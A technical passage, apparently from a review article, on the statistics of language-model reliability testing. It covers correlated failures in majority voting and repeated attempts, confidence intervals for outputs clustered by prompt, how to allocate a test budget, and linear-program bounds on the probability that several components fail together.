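Correlation matters less for votes when the components are unreliable, because voting then provides little benefit to lose. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a two-of-three vote in which each worker fails 39% of the time. The vote fails 33.8% of the time if the workers are independent, and about 37% of the time under one distribution that fits the measured correlation. When components fail more than half the time, assuming independence can even make the system look too risky. Three independent workers that each fail 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% if they are perfectly correlated.

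### Repeated attempts

If a system can check each attempt, for example by running a test suite on each program the model writes, it needs only one success in k attempts. If attempts succeed with average probability q, the chance of at least one success under independence is 1 − (1 − q)^k. But on a task with latent failure rate Θ, all k attempts fail with probability Θ^k, so the correct chance, averaged over tasks, is 1 − E[Θ^k].

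The textbook formula raises the average of Θ to the power k instead of averaging Θ^k. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an upward-bending curve is at least the curve's value at the average. Θ^k bends upwards for k of 2 or more, so E[Θ^k] ≥ (1 − q)^k, and the textbook formula overstates the chance of success whenever tasks differ in difficulty. In practice, many of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model has already solved or can hardly solve at all.

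The size of the overstatement again depends on more than ρ. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* proves this with the two populations mentioned earlier, which both have q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. In the first, success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 8.1. In the second, 10/19 of the tasks have a success rate of 19% and the rest can never be solved. The second population therefore has a mean of 0.19 × 10/19 = 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 × (0.19 − 0.1) = 0.009, which equals ρq(1 − q) with ρ = 0.1. The table shows the chance of at least one success.

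| Attempts | Textbook formula | Beta distribution | Two groups of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 35.3% | 34.3% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 90.3% | 52.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 52.6% |

The chance that two attempts both fail is exactly the same in the two populations, because it depends only on the mean and the pairwise correlation. The chance that three or more attempts all fail also depends on the averages of Θ³, Θ⁴ and so on, which the mean and correlation don't determine. At five attempts the curves are still only one point apart, so a tester who stops there learns very little about the result of a hundred attempts.

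Even without unsolvable tasks, the share of unsolved tasks falls much more slowly than the textbook formula suggests. If attempts are independent and q = 0.1, that share halves with every 6.6 further attempts. Bay and Yearick show that under a beta distribution it falls as a power of k. For the beta distribution in the table, each halving eventually takes a little more than twice as many attempts as the total so far.

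If the event is a harmful output, the same inequality means that assuming independence makes the model look too risky rather than too safe. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful, again with the beta distribution and ρ = 0.1, and a user sends one randomly chosen prompt ten times. The textbook formula gives a 65% chance of at least one harmful output, but the true chance is 52%. This is a series system, because staying safe requires all ten outputs to be harmless. If the user instead sends ten separately drawn prompts, the outputs are independent and 65% is correct.

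### Do separately produced answers fail separately?

Patel and colleagues assume that errors are independent across model calls because the calls use different random seeds and sampling temperatures. With a 5% error rate, the binomial formula then gives their headline failure rate of about 0.11% for five votes. But different seeds make outputs independent only for a fixed prompt. If error rates vary across tasks according to a beta distribution with ρ = 0.3, five votes fail 2.9% of the time, about 25 times as often. Assuming independence also makes the paper's long chain of single calls look worse than it probably is, which makes voting look like a stronger remedy.

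Their system uses several language models as well as different seeds, which should help somewhat. The paper also assumes that when models are wrong, they rarely give the same wrong answer. Under this assumption, two wrong answers to a four-option question match at most one-third of the time. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time.

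In the 1980s, software engineers debated whether they could build reliable software by having separate teams write versions of one program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave the reason for doubt in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let Θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input, and let p be the mean of Θ over inputs. Two versions written in isolation both fail on a random input with probability E[Θ²] = p² + Var(Θ). Assuming independent failures gives only p², which underestimates how often both fail unless every input is equally hard. The same objection applies to the Six Sigma calculation, with random seeds in place of teams.

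Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

But shared difficulty is not inevitable if the versions come from different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, gave each development method its own difficulty, Θ_A or Θ_B. The probability that one version of each kind fails is then

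p_A × p_B + Cov(Θ_A, Θ_B),

and the covariance can be negative. Suppose method A fails on 20% of the inputs in one half of the cases and never in the other half, and method B does the reverse. Each fails 10% of the time and they never fail together, which is better than the 1% expected under independence. Someone who combines language models would like to find such a pair. The agent pairs that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested all had positive covariances, including those from different vendors.

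*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks more encouraging. Three models read archived European Chemicals Agency web pages and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances. Each model read each page ten times, and a majority vote decided each statement. On the seven substances with two or more statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 30 of its 70 runs wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 7 of its 69 wrong. If their errors were independent, Gemini and Qwen would have failed together on about three runs, but they never did.

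Tunctürk and colleagues call this weak evidence about correlation, and the breakdown by substance shows why. All seven Gemini failures came from one substance. Qwen's 30 failures came from three substances, so it must have failed on all ten runs for each. The number of joint failures could therefore be about seven, if Gemini's difficult substance was also one of Qwen's three, or zero if it wasn't, but never three. If the two models' difficult substances were unrelated, the chance of zero joint failures would have been 4/7. For this question, the study has seven data points, one per substance, rather than 70.

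In the repeated runs, Qwen at temperature zero made an error every time on the same three pages, so a vote among ten Qwen runs would have failed on those pages too. The vote across different models masked 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to pay for three models.

Tunctürk and colleagues also test how much a common cause of failure would matter. Raising it from none to its maximum increases the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%. But they define the shared failure rate as a fraction of the strongest model's failure rate, which is close to zero here, so the two weaker models stay almost independent in every scenario, even though together they can outvote the strong one. If the substance that was difficult for Gemini had been one of those difficult for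 Qwen, the vote would have failed on about 10% of these runs, compared with the 4% that independence predicts.

The voting rule is also a component, in series with the models. If it fails with probability v, and the models produce a wrong majority with probability M, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)M, which is never lower than v. In the estimates by Tunctürk and colleagues, a voting rule that fails 5% of the time largely erases the system's advantage over the middle model. The only failed vote in their experiment was a failure of the voting rule. A server error removed Gemini's answer, the rule then required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them had left out a statement.

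## Which intervals for a single rate keep their coverage?

With a hundred or more prompts, several simple corrections restore the coverage that a naive interval loses. With ten prompts, the corrections disagree, and some still miss far too often. Suppose a tester collects 10 outputs on each of 10 prompts and counts the failures on each prompt:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, 10.

The estimated failure rate is 20%, and the target is the rate on prompts like these.

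| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Naive | 12% to 28% |
| Clustered standard error, ± 1.96 | 0% to 40% |
| Standard error from prompt means, 9 degrees of freedom | −4% to 44% |
| Generalised estimating equations, log-odds scale | 7% to 46% |
| Wilson, effective sample size | 7% to 46% |
| Wilson, also adjusted for degrees of freedom | 6% to 50% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 3% to 42% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | about 3% to 43% |
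| Beta-binomial, maximum likelihood | about 8% to 48% |
| Beta-binomial, Bayesian | about 10% to 48% |

Every correction makes the interval at least twice as wide as the naive one. The corrected intervals differ mostly in where their endpoints fall, which matters when deciding whether the rate could be 45%.

### Standard errors from whole prompts

The simplest correction treats each prompt's failure rate as one observation. The ten rates have a sample variance of 0.113, so the standard error of their mean is √(0.113/10) ≈ 0.106, or 2.7 times the naive 0.04. The tester doesn't need to estimate ρ, because the spread of the ten rates already reflects it. The method assumes only that the prompts are independent of each other.

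The multiplier 1.96 is right when the standard error is known. Here the standard error is estimated from ten numbers, so the tester should take the multiplier from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom (the number of prompts minus one), which is 2.26. The interval then runs from −4% to 44%. It includes impossible negative rates because it is symmetric, while estimates of a low rate are skewed towards high values.

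Clustered standard errors extend this approach to prompts with different numbers of outputs. Miller introduced them to language model evaluation from the social sciences, with the formula

SE² = (naive SE)² + (1/n²) × [sum of (Xᵢ − p̂)(Xⱼ − p̂) over all ordered pairs of different outputs on the same prompt].

This is the general formula for the variance of an average, with each unknown covariance replaced by a product from the data. In the example, a pair of failures contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, a pair of successes 0.04, and a mixed pair −0.16. These contributions sum to 86, so SE² = 0.0016 + 0.0086 and the standard error is 0.101. This standard error is 5% smaller than the 0.106 above because Miller's formula has no small-sample correction. Multiplying SE² by k/(k − 1), where k is the number of prompts, removes the difference.

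The prompt that always fails contributes 57.6 of the 86. If the tester had not drawn it, the estimate from the other nine would have been 11%, with a standard error of 0.066. This is the few-cluster problem. A small sample often misses the rare hard prompts, and then both the estimate and its standard error are too low.

Generalised estimating equations (GEE), a regression method for clustered data, have the same weakness. The tester supplies a working assumption about the correlation, such as the same ρ for every pair of outputs on a prompt. The method uses this assumption to weight the outputs, then computes the standard error from whole clusters, much as Miller does, so with many clusters the standard error is right even if the assumption is wrong.

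For a single rate, each output on a prompt with mᵢ outputs gets a weight proportional to 1/(1 + (mᵢ − 1)ρ). The weights are equal in the example, so the estimate stays at 20% and the standard error at 0.101. The usual version of this method builds the interval on the log-odds scale and converts it back, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1. If prompts have different numbers of outputs, the weighting keeps a few prompts with many outputs from dominating the estimate. It can also change which rate is estimated, because prompts with many outputs, such as popular requests in a log, may fail at a different rate from the rest.

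### A Wilson interval with fewer outputs

The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is calculated at each candidate p rather than at the estimate p̂, so the limits stay between 0 and 1. To allow for clustering, the tester replaces n with the effective sample size, p̂(1 − p̂)/SE² = 0.16/0.0113 ≈ 14. The interval then runs from 7% to 46%.

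This still treats the standard error as known. Anglin therefore follows earlier work on surveys and multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier for k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, 14.1 × (1.96/2.26)² ≈ 10.6, and the interval widens to between 6% and 50%. Anglin calculates the effective sample size from an estimate of ρ instead, which is 0.62 here and gives 15 before the adjustment and nearly the same interval.

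### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap avoids formulas for the standard error.

1. Draw ten prompts with replacement from the ten in the data, and keep all ten outputs of each prompt drawn.
2. Compute the failure rate of this new data set.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates.

In the example, these percentiles are 3% and 42%. The method assumes that prompts are independent, and it works for statistics with no convenient standard error formula. But the interval is too narrow when there are few prompts, because the standard deviation of the resampled rates (0.101 in the example) lacks the small-sample correction and the percentiles don't adjust for small samples as the t distribution's larger multiplier does.

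After drawing a prompt, the hierarchical bootstrap also draws ten outputs with replacement from that prompt's ten outputs. In the example this changes little, because most prompts failed either every time or never, and resampling their outputs gives the same failure rate.

### Modelling the spread of failure rates

The beta-binomial model assumes that the latent failure rate Θ follows a beta distribution across prompts, and that outputs are independent given the prompt. Its two parameters can be written as the mean p and the correlation ρ. Their maximum likelihood estimates are about 23% for p and a little under 0.6 for ρ. The estimate of p differs from the observed 20% because maximum likelihood fits the model to the whole pattern of counts. The interval in the table contains every p that, with the best-fitting ρ for that p, makes the data at least 15% as probable as the overall best fit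 does. The 15% cutoff relies on a large-sample approximation, so with ten prompts it is only a guide.

A Bayesian version adds a prior distribution for each parameter and reports a range that contains p with 95% probability, given the data and the model. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior for p and an exponential prior with a mean of 1 for d = 1/ρ − 1. Their code draws 10,000 pairs of p and d from these priors, weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair, resamples the pairs by weight, and takes percentiles of p. Other hierarchical models add more levels, such as questions within passages.

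With few clusters, the data provide little information about ρ, so the prior largely determines the interval's width. Half of this prior lies above ρ = 0.59, which suits the example but not the programming tasks that Qiu studied, where ρ within a repository was about 0.04. The smallest ρ among 10,000 draws from the prior is typically about 0.09, so the code would almost never draw a value as low as 0.04, and the interval would be too wide. A tester who expects weak clustering should change the prior.

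### What happens with few clusters?

Intervals can lose coverage even without clustering. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated tests with 15 to 100 items and one pass-or-fail result per item. Across all settings, the Wilson interval covered the true rate 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the t interval and 82.5% for the bootstrap. With 15 items, coverage fell to 72% for the t interval and 69% for the bootstrap. In the worst setting, the bootstrap covered the true rate 17% of the time and Wilson 91%. Extra outputs on the same items would help little if ρ is high.

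Qiu tried the cluster bootstrap on the mathematics problems that share templates.

| Templates × problems per template | Naive interval | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

On tests of 40 programming tasks, resampling whole repositories gave 91% coverage when the tasks came from eight repositories. Coverage fell to 82% and then 53% with fewer repositories, and to zero when all 40 tasks came from one. Resampling a single repository returns the same data every time, so the interval has no width. The naive interval still had 83% coverage in that case, so with very few clusters, correcting for them by resampling can be worse than ignoring them.

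Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier systems' results on the same problems and widen the naive interval by a factor of √D, where D is the design effect. With ten templates, the naive standard error of about 3.4 points becomes 3.4 × √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 9.4, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.24. This works even with one cluster, if the new system's ρ is similar to that of the earlier systems.

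If no earlier results exist, Anglin's adjustments are the best-supported option for a single rate. In simulations with 5 to 50 people, the plain interval of ± 1.96 standard errors covered the true rate less than 95% of the time, even with the effective sample size. Agresti–Coull intervals did much better. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, their coverage was 93.0% with the effective sample size alone and 94.7% when Anglin also adjusted for degrees of freedom. The adjusted Wilson interval was similarly accurate. The adjustments widen the intervals, and with fewer than ten people the adjusted Agresti–Coull intervals were wider than those from the other methods. Anglin tested only one combination of accuracy and ρ, with rates that followed a beta distribution.

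Bowyer and colleagues simulated 2, 6, 20 and 60 clusters of five questions, with 20,000 data sets at each size. They found only a Bayesian model of the clusters reliable at every sample size. The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both undercovered. The team also tried Wilson intervals that ignored the clusters, but not Wilson intervals with an effective sample size. They write that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data.

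Their main simulation also favours the Bayesian interval, because it draws the true rate and the strength of clustering, ρ, from the interval's own priors. Under those conditions, a correctly computed 95% Bayesian interval covers the true rate 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The Bayesian interval still did well in further runs that changed the distribution of the true rate or fixed the rate at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, so it tolerates a wrong prior for the rate. But every run used a beta distribution for the rates within a data set and drew ρ from the interval's own prior, so the simulations didn't test a wrong prior for ρ.

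### Why do Anglin and Indeed rank the bootstraps differently?

Indeed recommends the cluster bootstrap. In its simulations with 100 to 400 inputs and 2 to 5 outputs per input, that method's coverage stayed between 94.8% and 95.8%, while the hierarchical bootstrap covered about 99%. Anglin prefers the hierarchical bootstrap when each person contributes many texts. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, it covered 94.7% and the cluster bootstrap 91.7%. (Both of Anglin's versions add an invented person with one success and one failure, which steadies the bootstrap when rates are near 0 or 1.)

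The hierarchical bootstrap counts some of the randomness twice. Resampling whole prompts already reproduces both the differences between prompts and the chance variation in each prompt's outputs. Resampling outputs within each prompt then adds the chance variation again. With many prompts, the resulting variance is too large by a fraction

(1 − 1/m)(1 − ρ)/D.

In Indeed's simulations, ρ was about 0.025. With five outputs per input, D = 1.1 and the fraction is 0.71, so the interval's predicted width is √1.71 ≈ 1.31 times the correct width. The measured ratio was also 1.31. An interval that wide should cover the true rate 99.0% of the time, and in the simulation with 200 inputs it did so 98.9% of the time.

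In Anglin's simulations with 30 texts per person, D is about 4.2 and the hierarchical bootstrap interval is only about 10% wider than the cluster bootstrap interval. With 20 people, the cluster interval is about 9% too narrow because it lacks the small-sample correction and the larger multiplier, so the two errors almost cancel in the hierarchical interval. With three texts per person, the hierarchical interval is about 22% wider, which more than offsets the shortfall. Anglin found the hierarchical bootstrap too cautious in that case and recommends the cluster bootstrap.

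The two sets of results agree. With few clusters, the hierarchical bootstrap has good coverage only because two errors happen to offset each other, and changing ρ, m or the number of clusters can undo this. With a hundred or more prompts, the cluster bootstrap is the better default. When nearly all the variation is between prompts, the choice between the two hardly matters. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) simulated tests with 99 programming problems and five runs each, based on real models' results. The hierarchical bootstrap's coverage was between 94.9% and 95.6%, and the second resampling step widened the intervals by only 0.3% to 4.8%.

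A tester estimating a simple failure rate from many prompts doesn't need a bootstrap. With 200 inputs and five outputs each, Indeed measured 94.7% coverage for the ordinary normal interval computed from input means and 95.2% for the cluster bootstrap, and the two intervals had almost identical widths.

### Should the budget go to prompts or to outputs?

With k prompts and m outputs per prompt, the estimated rate has variance p(1 − p)/k × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Suppose first that the only limit is on the total number of outputs, T = km. Substituting k = T/m gives p(1 − p)/T × [mρ + 1 − ρ], which grows with m if ρ is positive, so the tester should use one output per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of average. One output per prompt also removes the need to estimate ρ, and an ordinary Wilson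 interval is then correct.

But new prompts usually cost something, because someone has to write them and often has to work out the right answer. Let a prompt cost a and an output cost b, so that the total budget is k(a + mb). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

(a + mb) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = aρ + b(1 − ρ) + mbρ + a(1 − ρ)/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. Setting the derivative to zero gives bρ = a(1 − ρ)/m², so the best number of outputs per prompt is

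m = √[(a/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a prompt costs ten times as much as an output and ρ = 0.25, the best m is 5.5. Any m from 3 to 10 keeps the variance within about 9% of the minimum, but with 50 outputs per prompt the variance would be 2.7 times the minimum. At ρ = 0.74, as for Qiu's templates, the best m is about 2. Indeed suggests starting with three to five outputs per prompt, partly so that the tester can estimate ρ. When there are few prompts, even fewer outputs per prompt may be better, because additional prompts also add degrees of freedom.

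The tester may run out of questions before using up the budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) planned a test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, after a 30-question pilot. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the plan first used the remaining 170 questions and then added new wordings of the instructions. A strategy that only added questions stopped improving once it had used all 200.

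If the target is a fixed list of N prompts, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance from the choice of k prompts as (1 − k/N) × S²/k, where S² is the variance between the prompts on the list. This term disappears when the tester runs the whole list. Repeated outputs then reduce all the remaining uncertainty, and they help most on prompts with unpredictable results. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes Neyman allocation, a survey sampling method that gives each prompt a number of outputs proportional to the standard deviation of its results. If half of 100 prompts never fail and the others fail 40% of the time, all 1,000 outputs should go to the second half, which narrows the interval from ± 2.1 points with an equal split to ± 1.5 points.

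The tester doesn't know these standard deviations, so under the proposal they estimate them from a small first round. This can bias the result. Suppose a prompt fails 10% of the time and the first round has five outputs. With 59% probability, none of them fails, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the prompt gets no more outputs and a recorded rate of zero. Otherwise, the prompt may get many more outputs, and its recorded rate ends up near 10%. On average, the recorded rate is then close to 4%. To avoid this, the tester can give every prompt at least a few new outputs in the second round and compute the rates from those alone.

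*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also targets the score on a fixed benchmark, and one of its methods guarantees coverage for any fixed set of outcomes. Another method uses disagreements between runs of the same task. In a replay of results from a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model, this method gave narrower intervals on average than an even allocation for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

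### The same prompts given to several models

Suppose a second model takes the ten-prompt test and fails 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10 times, with the prompts in the same order. Its failure rate is 24%, and the interval for either model alone extends about 24 points to each side. But on every prompt, the difference between the models' failure rates is either 0 or 10 points. The mean difference is 4 points with a standard error of 1.6, so a t interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points. If prompts share a passage, Miller applies the clustered formula to these differences and sums over all pairs within each passage.

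If the target is instead the average failure rate of models in general, outputs are correlated when they share a prompt or a model. Clustering by only one of these is not enough, because the variance must include the covariance of every pair that shares either. One can add the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by model, then subtract the variance clustered by prompt-model combination, because the first two each count the pairs that share both.

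For example, suppose five models each answer 100 prompts once. Let the variance between prompts be 0.03, the variance between models 0.01, and the remaining variance of a single output 0.12. The variance of the overall average is then

0.03/100 + 0.01/5 + 0.12/500 ≈ 0.0025,

which gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Clustering by prompt alone leaves out the middle term and gives 2.3 points. More prompts barely help, since most of the variance comes from having only five models. With so few, the clustered variance by model is also a poor estimate, so the few-cluster problem returns. If the target is the average for these five models only, the middle term doesn't belong in the calculation.

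### Outputs in a sequence

When each output depends on recent ones, the tester can cut the sequence into blocks and treat each block as a cluster. Longer blocks are closer to independent, because only outputs near a boundary are strongly correlated with the next block. In the earlier example, where the correlation halved with every step, the design effect was 3. Blocks of 5 outputs account for a design effect of only 2.2, which gives about 91% coverage. Blocks of 50 account for 2.9 and give nearly 95%, if there are enough of them. But 1,000 outputs make only 20 blocks of 50, so the tester again needs the multiplier for few clusters.

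Blocks don't help if something affects the entire sequence, such as a setting that stays the same throughout a session. The tester then needs several sessions and should treat each one as a cluster. Indeed warns that its results assume successive runs are independent, which may not hold if there is caching or an interface that keeps state from earlier calls.

### Checking coverage by simulation

No published simulation will match a tester's own design exactly, but the tester can run one before collecting any data.

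1. Choose a distribution of Θ across prompts and calculate its mean, which is the true rate.
2. Draw the planned number of prompts from it, and then the planned number of outputs for each prompt.
3. Compute the interval exactly as for real data, including any estimate of ρ.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and count how often the interval contains the true rate.

With 2,000 repetitions and coverage near 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is √(0.95 × 0.05/2,000) ≈ 0.5 points, so Indeed treats deviations of less than about one point as possible noise. The tester should also count misses above and below the true rate separately, because the main concern in a safety test is an upper limit that is too low.

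The choice of distribution matters more than the number of repetitions. Suppose one prompt in five always fails and the rest never do. For a sample of ten prompts, the coverage of the t interval can be calculated exactly. The interval misses the true rate if the sample contains no failing prompts (probability 10.7%) or at least six (0.6%). Coverage is therefore 89%, and nearly all the misses come from samples with no failures. A simulation based on a milder distribution could make the same interval look safe, so the tester should try several distributions, including one with rare prompts that nearly always fail and one that violates the assumptions behind the interval.

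## How can a joint failure probability be bounded without assuming independence?

The safest way is to run the whole system and count its failures, which requires no model of how the components depend on each other. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four copies of one model, all four succeeded on 382 of the 717 tasks. For such data they recommend the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is an exact binomial bound. Its lower limit here is a success rate of about 50%, the rate at which 382 or more successes would have a probability of 5%. If the tasks are independent draws from the target population, a limit computed this way is at or below the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies, whatever the sample size.

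A tester may need to estimate the joint failure probability before the system exists, or after replacing one of its components. The available data then describe only single components, or perhaps pairs. Many joint probabilities are compatible with those data, but the tester can still work out the highest and the lowest.

### What do the single success rates imply?

The probability that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the failure rates. The probability that all of them succeed can't exceed the success rate of the weakest. For any number of components, this gives the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

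max(0, 1 − sum of failure rates) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ smallest success rate.

The true value equals the lower bound if no two components fail on the same task, which is possible only if the failure rates sum to at most 1. It equals the upper bound if the other components fail only on tasks that the weakest component also fails. Both cases are consistent with the individual failure rates, so those rates alone can't give tighter bounds.

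If four components each succeed on 75% of tasks, their failure rates sum to 100%, so the lower bound on the probability that all four succeed is zero. The probability is zero if each component fails on a different quarter of the tasks. In general, the lower bound is zero whenever the average success rate of m components is at most 1 − 1/m. If the four components each succeed on 99% of tasks, the probability that all four succeed is between 96% and 99%, and assuming independence would give 96.06%. For components this reliable, a tester who needs all four to succeed can use the lower bound instead, which is only 0.06 percentage points lower.

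The independence product can overstate a series system's chance of success by only a limited amount. Helcig and Jaggi (2026) show in *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* that if K answers to one question each have a fixed chance of being correct, dependence between them can raise the chance of at least one correct answer by at most (1 − 1/K)^K above its value under independence. The same bound applies to the chance of at least one failure, so the product for a series system can be too high by at most 25 percentage points for two components, 32 for four and 37 for any number. Four components at 75% and the chain of 100 steps at 99% both reach the limit for their number of components, since their products are 31.6% and 36.6% but the true chance of success could be zero.

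The bound is much looser for a redundant system, because the probability that all components fail can be as high as the smallest failure rate. For the two checkers this is 10%, ten times the 1% that independence would give, so adding the second checker does not lower the bound.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* uses the sum of failure rates to limit the chance that a checker ever accepts a wrong conclusion in a long series of checks. If a project makes 1,000 checks and can tolerate a 5% chance of any wrong acceptance, each check may have an error probability of up to 0.005%. The checks can depend on each other, but each limit has to hold whatever happened in the earlier checks. A low average error rate on a fixed test set doesn't establish that, especially if the system being checked learns from rejected attempts.

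### A linear program over the joint outcomes

The tester can narrow the range considerably by using data on pairs in a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. Bhardwaj and colleagues trace the idea to a problem George Boole posed in 1854.

1. The unknowns are the probabilities of all patterns of success and failure. Three components have eight patterns.
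2. No probability is negative, and together they sum to 1.
3. Each measured rate adds a constraint. For example, the probabilities of all patterns in which components 1 and 2 succeed must sum to their measured joint success rate.
4. The program minimises, then maximises, the probability of the event of interest, such as success of all components.

The measured rates are compatible with exactly the values between the two results, so these results are the ends of the identified set.

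The three-component example from the fitted copula is small enough to solve by hand. Each component succeeds with probability p = 0.6, and each pair succeeds together with probability q = 0.465. Let x be the unknown probability that all three succeed. Components 1 and 2 succeed without component 3 with probability q − x, and the same goes for the other pairs. Component 1 alone succeeds with probability

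p − 2(q − x) − x = p − 2q + x.

This can't be negative, so x ≥ 2q − p ≈ 0.330. q − x can't be negative either, so x ≤ 0.465. The probability that all three fail is 1 − 3p + 3q − x, which stays positive over this range and so adds no limit. The lower bound is the true rate in the earlier counterexample.

The same constraints bound other events too, since every pattern's probability is now a formula in x.

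| The system succeeds if | Under independence | Given single rates | Given single and pairwise rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three components succeed | 21.6% | 0% to 60% | 33.0% to 46.5% |
| at least two succeed | 64.8% | 40% to 90% | 46.5% to 73.5% |
| at least one succeeds | 93.6% | 60% to 100% | 73.5% to 87.0% |

In the top and bottom rows, the pairwise rates rule out the value that independence would give. They tighten the bounds least for a two-of-three vote, because they don't determine whether joint successes occur two or three at a time.

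A pairwise rate has to come from tasks that both components attempted. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software uses the linear program unless the tester declares that the whole system ran on every task, so that forgetting the declaration only makes the floor lower than necessary. This default doesn't protect a tester who pairs results from separate test sets. Pairwise rates computed that way come out close to the independence products. With only two components, the pairwise rate is itself the answer, so the linear program returns the product it was supposed to replace. The tester can't detect this error from the table of results, which looks the same whether the tasks were shared or separate.

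### How much does sampling error cost?

Measured rates are estimates, so the program has to allow for their errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each rate and let the rate take any value inside it. They keep the overall coverage at 95% with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error equally among the intervals. With 14 rates, each interval may miss its true rate with probability 0.36%. The chance that any of them misses is then at most 5%, even though the estimates depend on each other. If none misses, the true distribution is among those the program considers, so the program's minimum, which is the certified floor, can't exceed the true probability.

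The four copies of one model show what this costs in practice.

| Rates used | Range if the measured rates were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single and 6 pairwise | 50.8% to 55.7% | 24.6% |
| The same, plus 4 triple | 52.7% to 53.4% | 41.2% |
| Direct count of joint successes | 53.3% | about 50% |

Including triples in the program raises the certified floor by 16.6 points, mainly because sampling errors then add up less. The paper emphasises that the triples narrow the range of exact values by 86%, but that range was under five points wide to begin with, and its lower end rises by only two points.

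A simple inequality shows why. Take the tasks on which worker 1 succeeds, count how many of the other three also succeed, and subtract two. The result is 1 if all of them succeed and zero or less otherwise. Averaging over all tasks gives

P(all four succeed) ≥ q₁₂ + q₁₃ + q₁₄ − 2s₁,

where s₁ is worker 1's success rate and q₁₂ is the joint success rate of workers 1 and 2. Each interval extends roughly 5.2 points to either side. In the worst case, three of these errors count once and the error in s₁ counts twice, for a total of 26 points. That accounts for almost the whole drop from 50.8% to 24.6%. With triple rates t, a similar argument gives

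P(all four succeed) ≥ (t₁₂₃ + t₁₂₄ + t₁₃₄ − s₁)/2.

Here the errors add up to only two half-widths, or about 11 points.

The certified floor is conservative mostly because it allows every rate to be wrong in the worst direction at once, and only a little because the dependence is unknown. The rates in this test all come from the same tasks, and their errors partly cancel. An ordinary 95% lower bound computed directly on the pairwise expression, averaged over the four workers, would be roughly 47%, but it relies on a normal approximation that the certified floor doesn't need.

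Adding more rates could lower the certified floor, because the Bonferroni correction widens every interval. To prevent this, the tester can divide the 5% among the largest set of rates under consideration, regardless of which ones the program uses. Dividing it among all 14 rates lowers the pairwise floor from 24.6% to 23.6%. All 14 intervals then hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so the tester may also choose among them after seeing the data.

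In the simulations where the fitted copula's coverage fell to 1%, the certified floor was at or below the true rate in all 1,600 runs. That is more caution than a 95% bound needs. (The lead author's company develops the software that computes these floors, though its analysis scripts are public.)

### Many components, and tasks that resemble each other

The number of patterns doubles with each added component. Four components have 16 patterns, but fifty have about 10¹⁵, too many to list in a program. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest bounding parts of a large system and combining the results, but how much precision this loses is unknown.

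A smaller program is enough if the tester cares only about how many components succeed. Its unknowns are the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, … successes, so fifty components give 51 unknowns. Its constraints use the average single and pairwise rates. The bounds are valid for any components, and they are as tight as the full program's if all components have the same rates.

For the chance of at least one success there is also a formula. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* derives it for n attempts with average success rate q and correlation ρ between any two attempts:

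P(at least one success) ≥ nq/(1 + (n − 1)[q + ρ(1 − q)]).

With q = ρ = 0.1 and ten attempts, the bound is 37%, below the true values of 52% and 46% for the two populations of tasks compared earlier. As n grows, the bound approaches 52.6%, which equals the limit for the population in which 47% of tasks can never be solved, so no better bound is possible from the mean and correlation alone with unlimited attempts.

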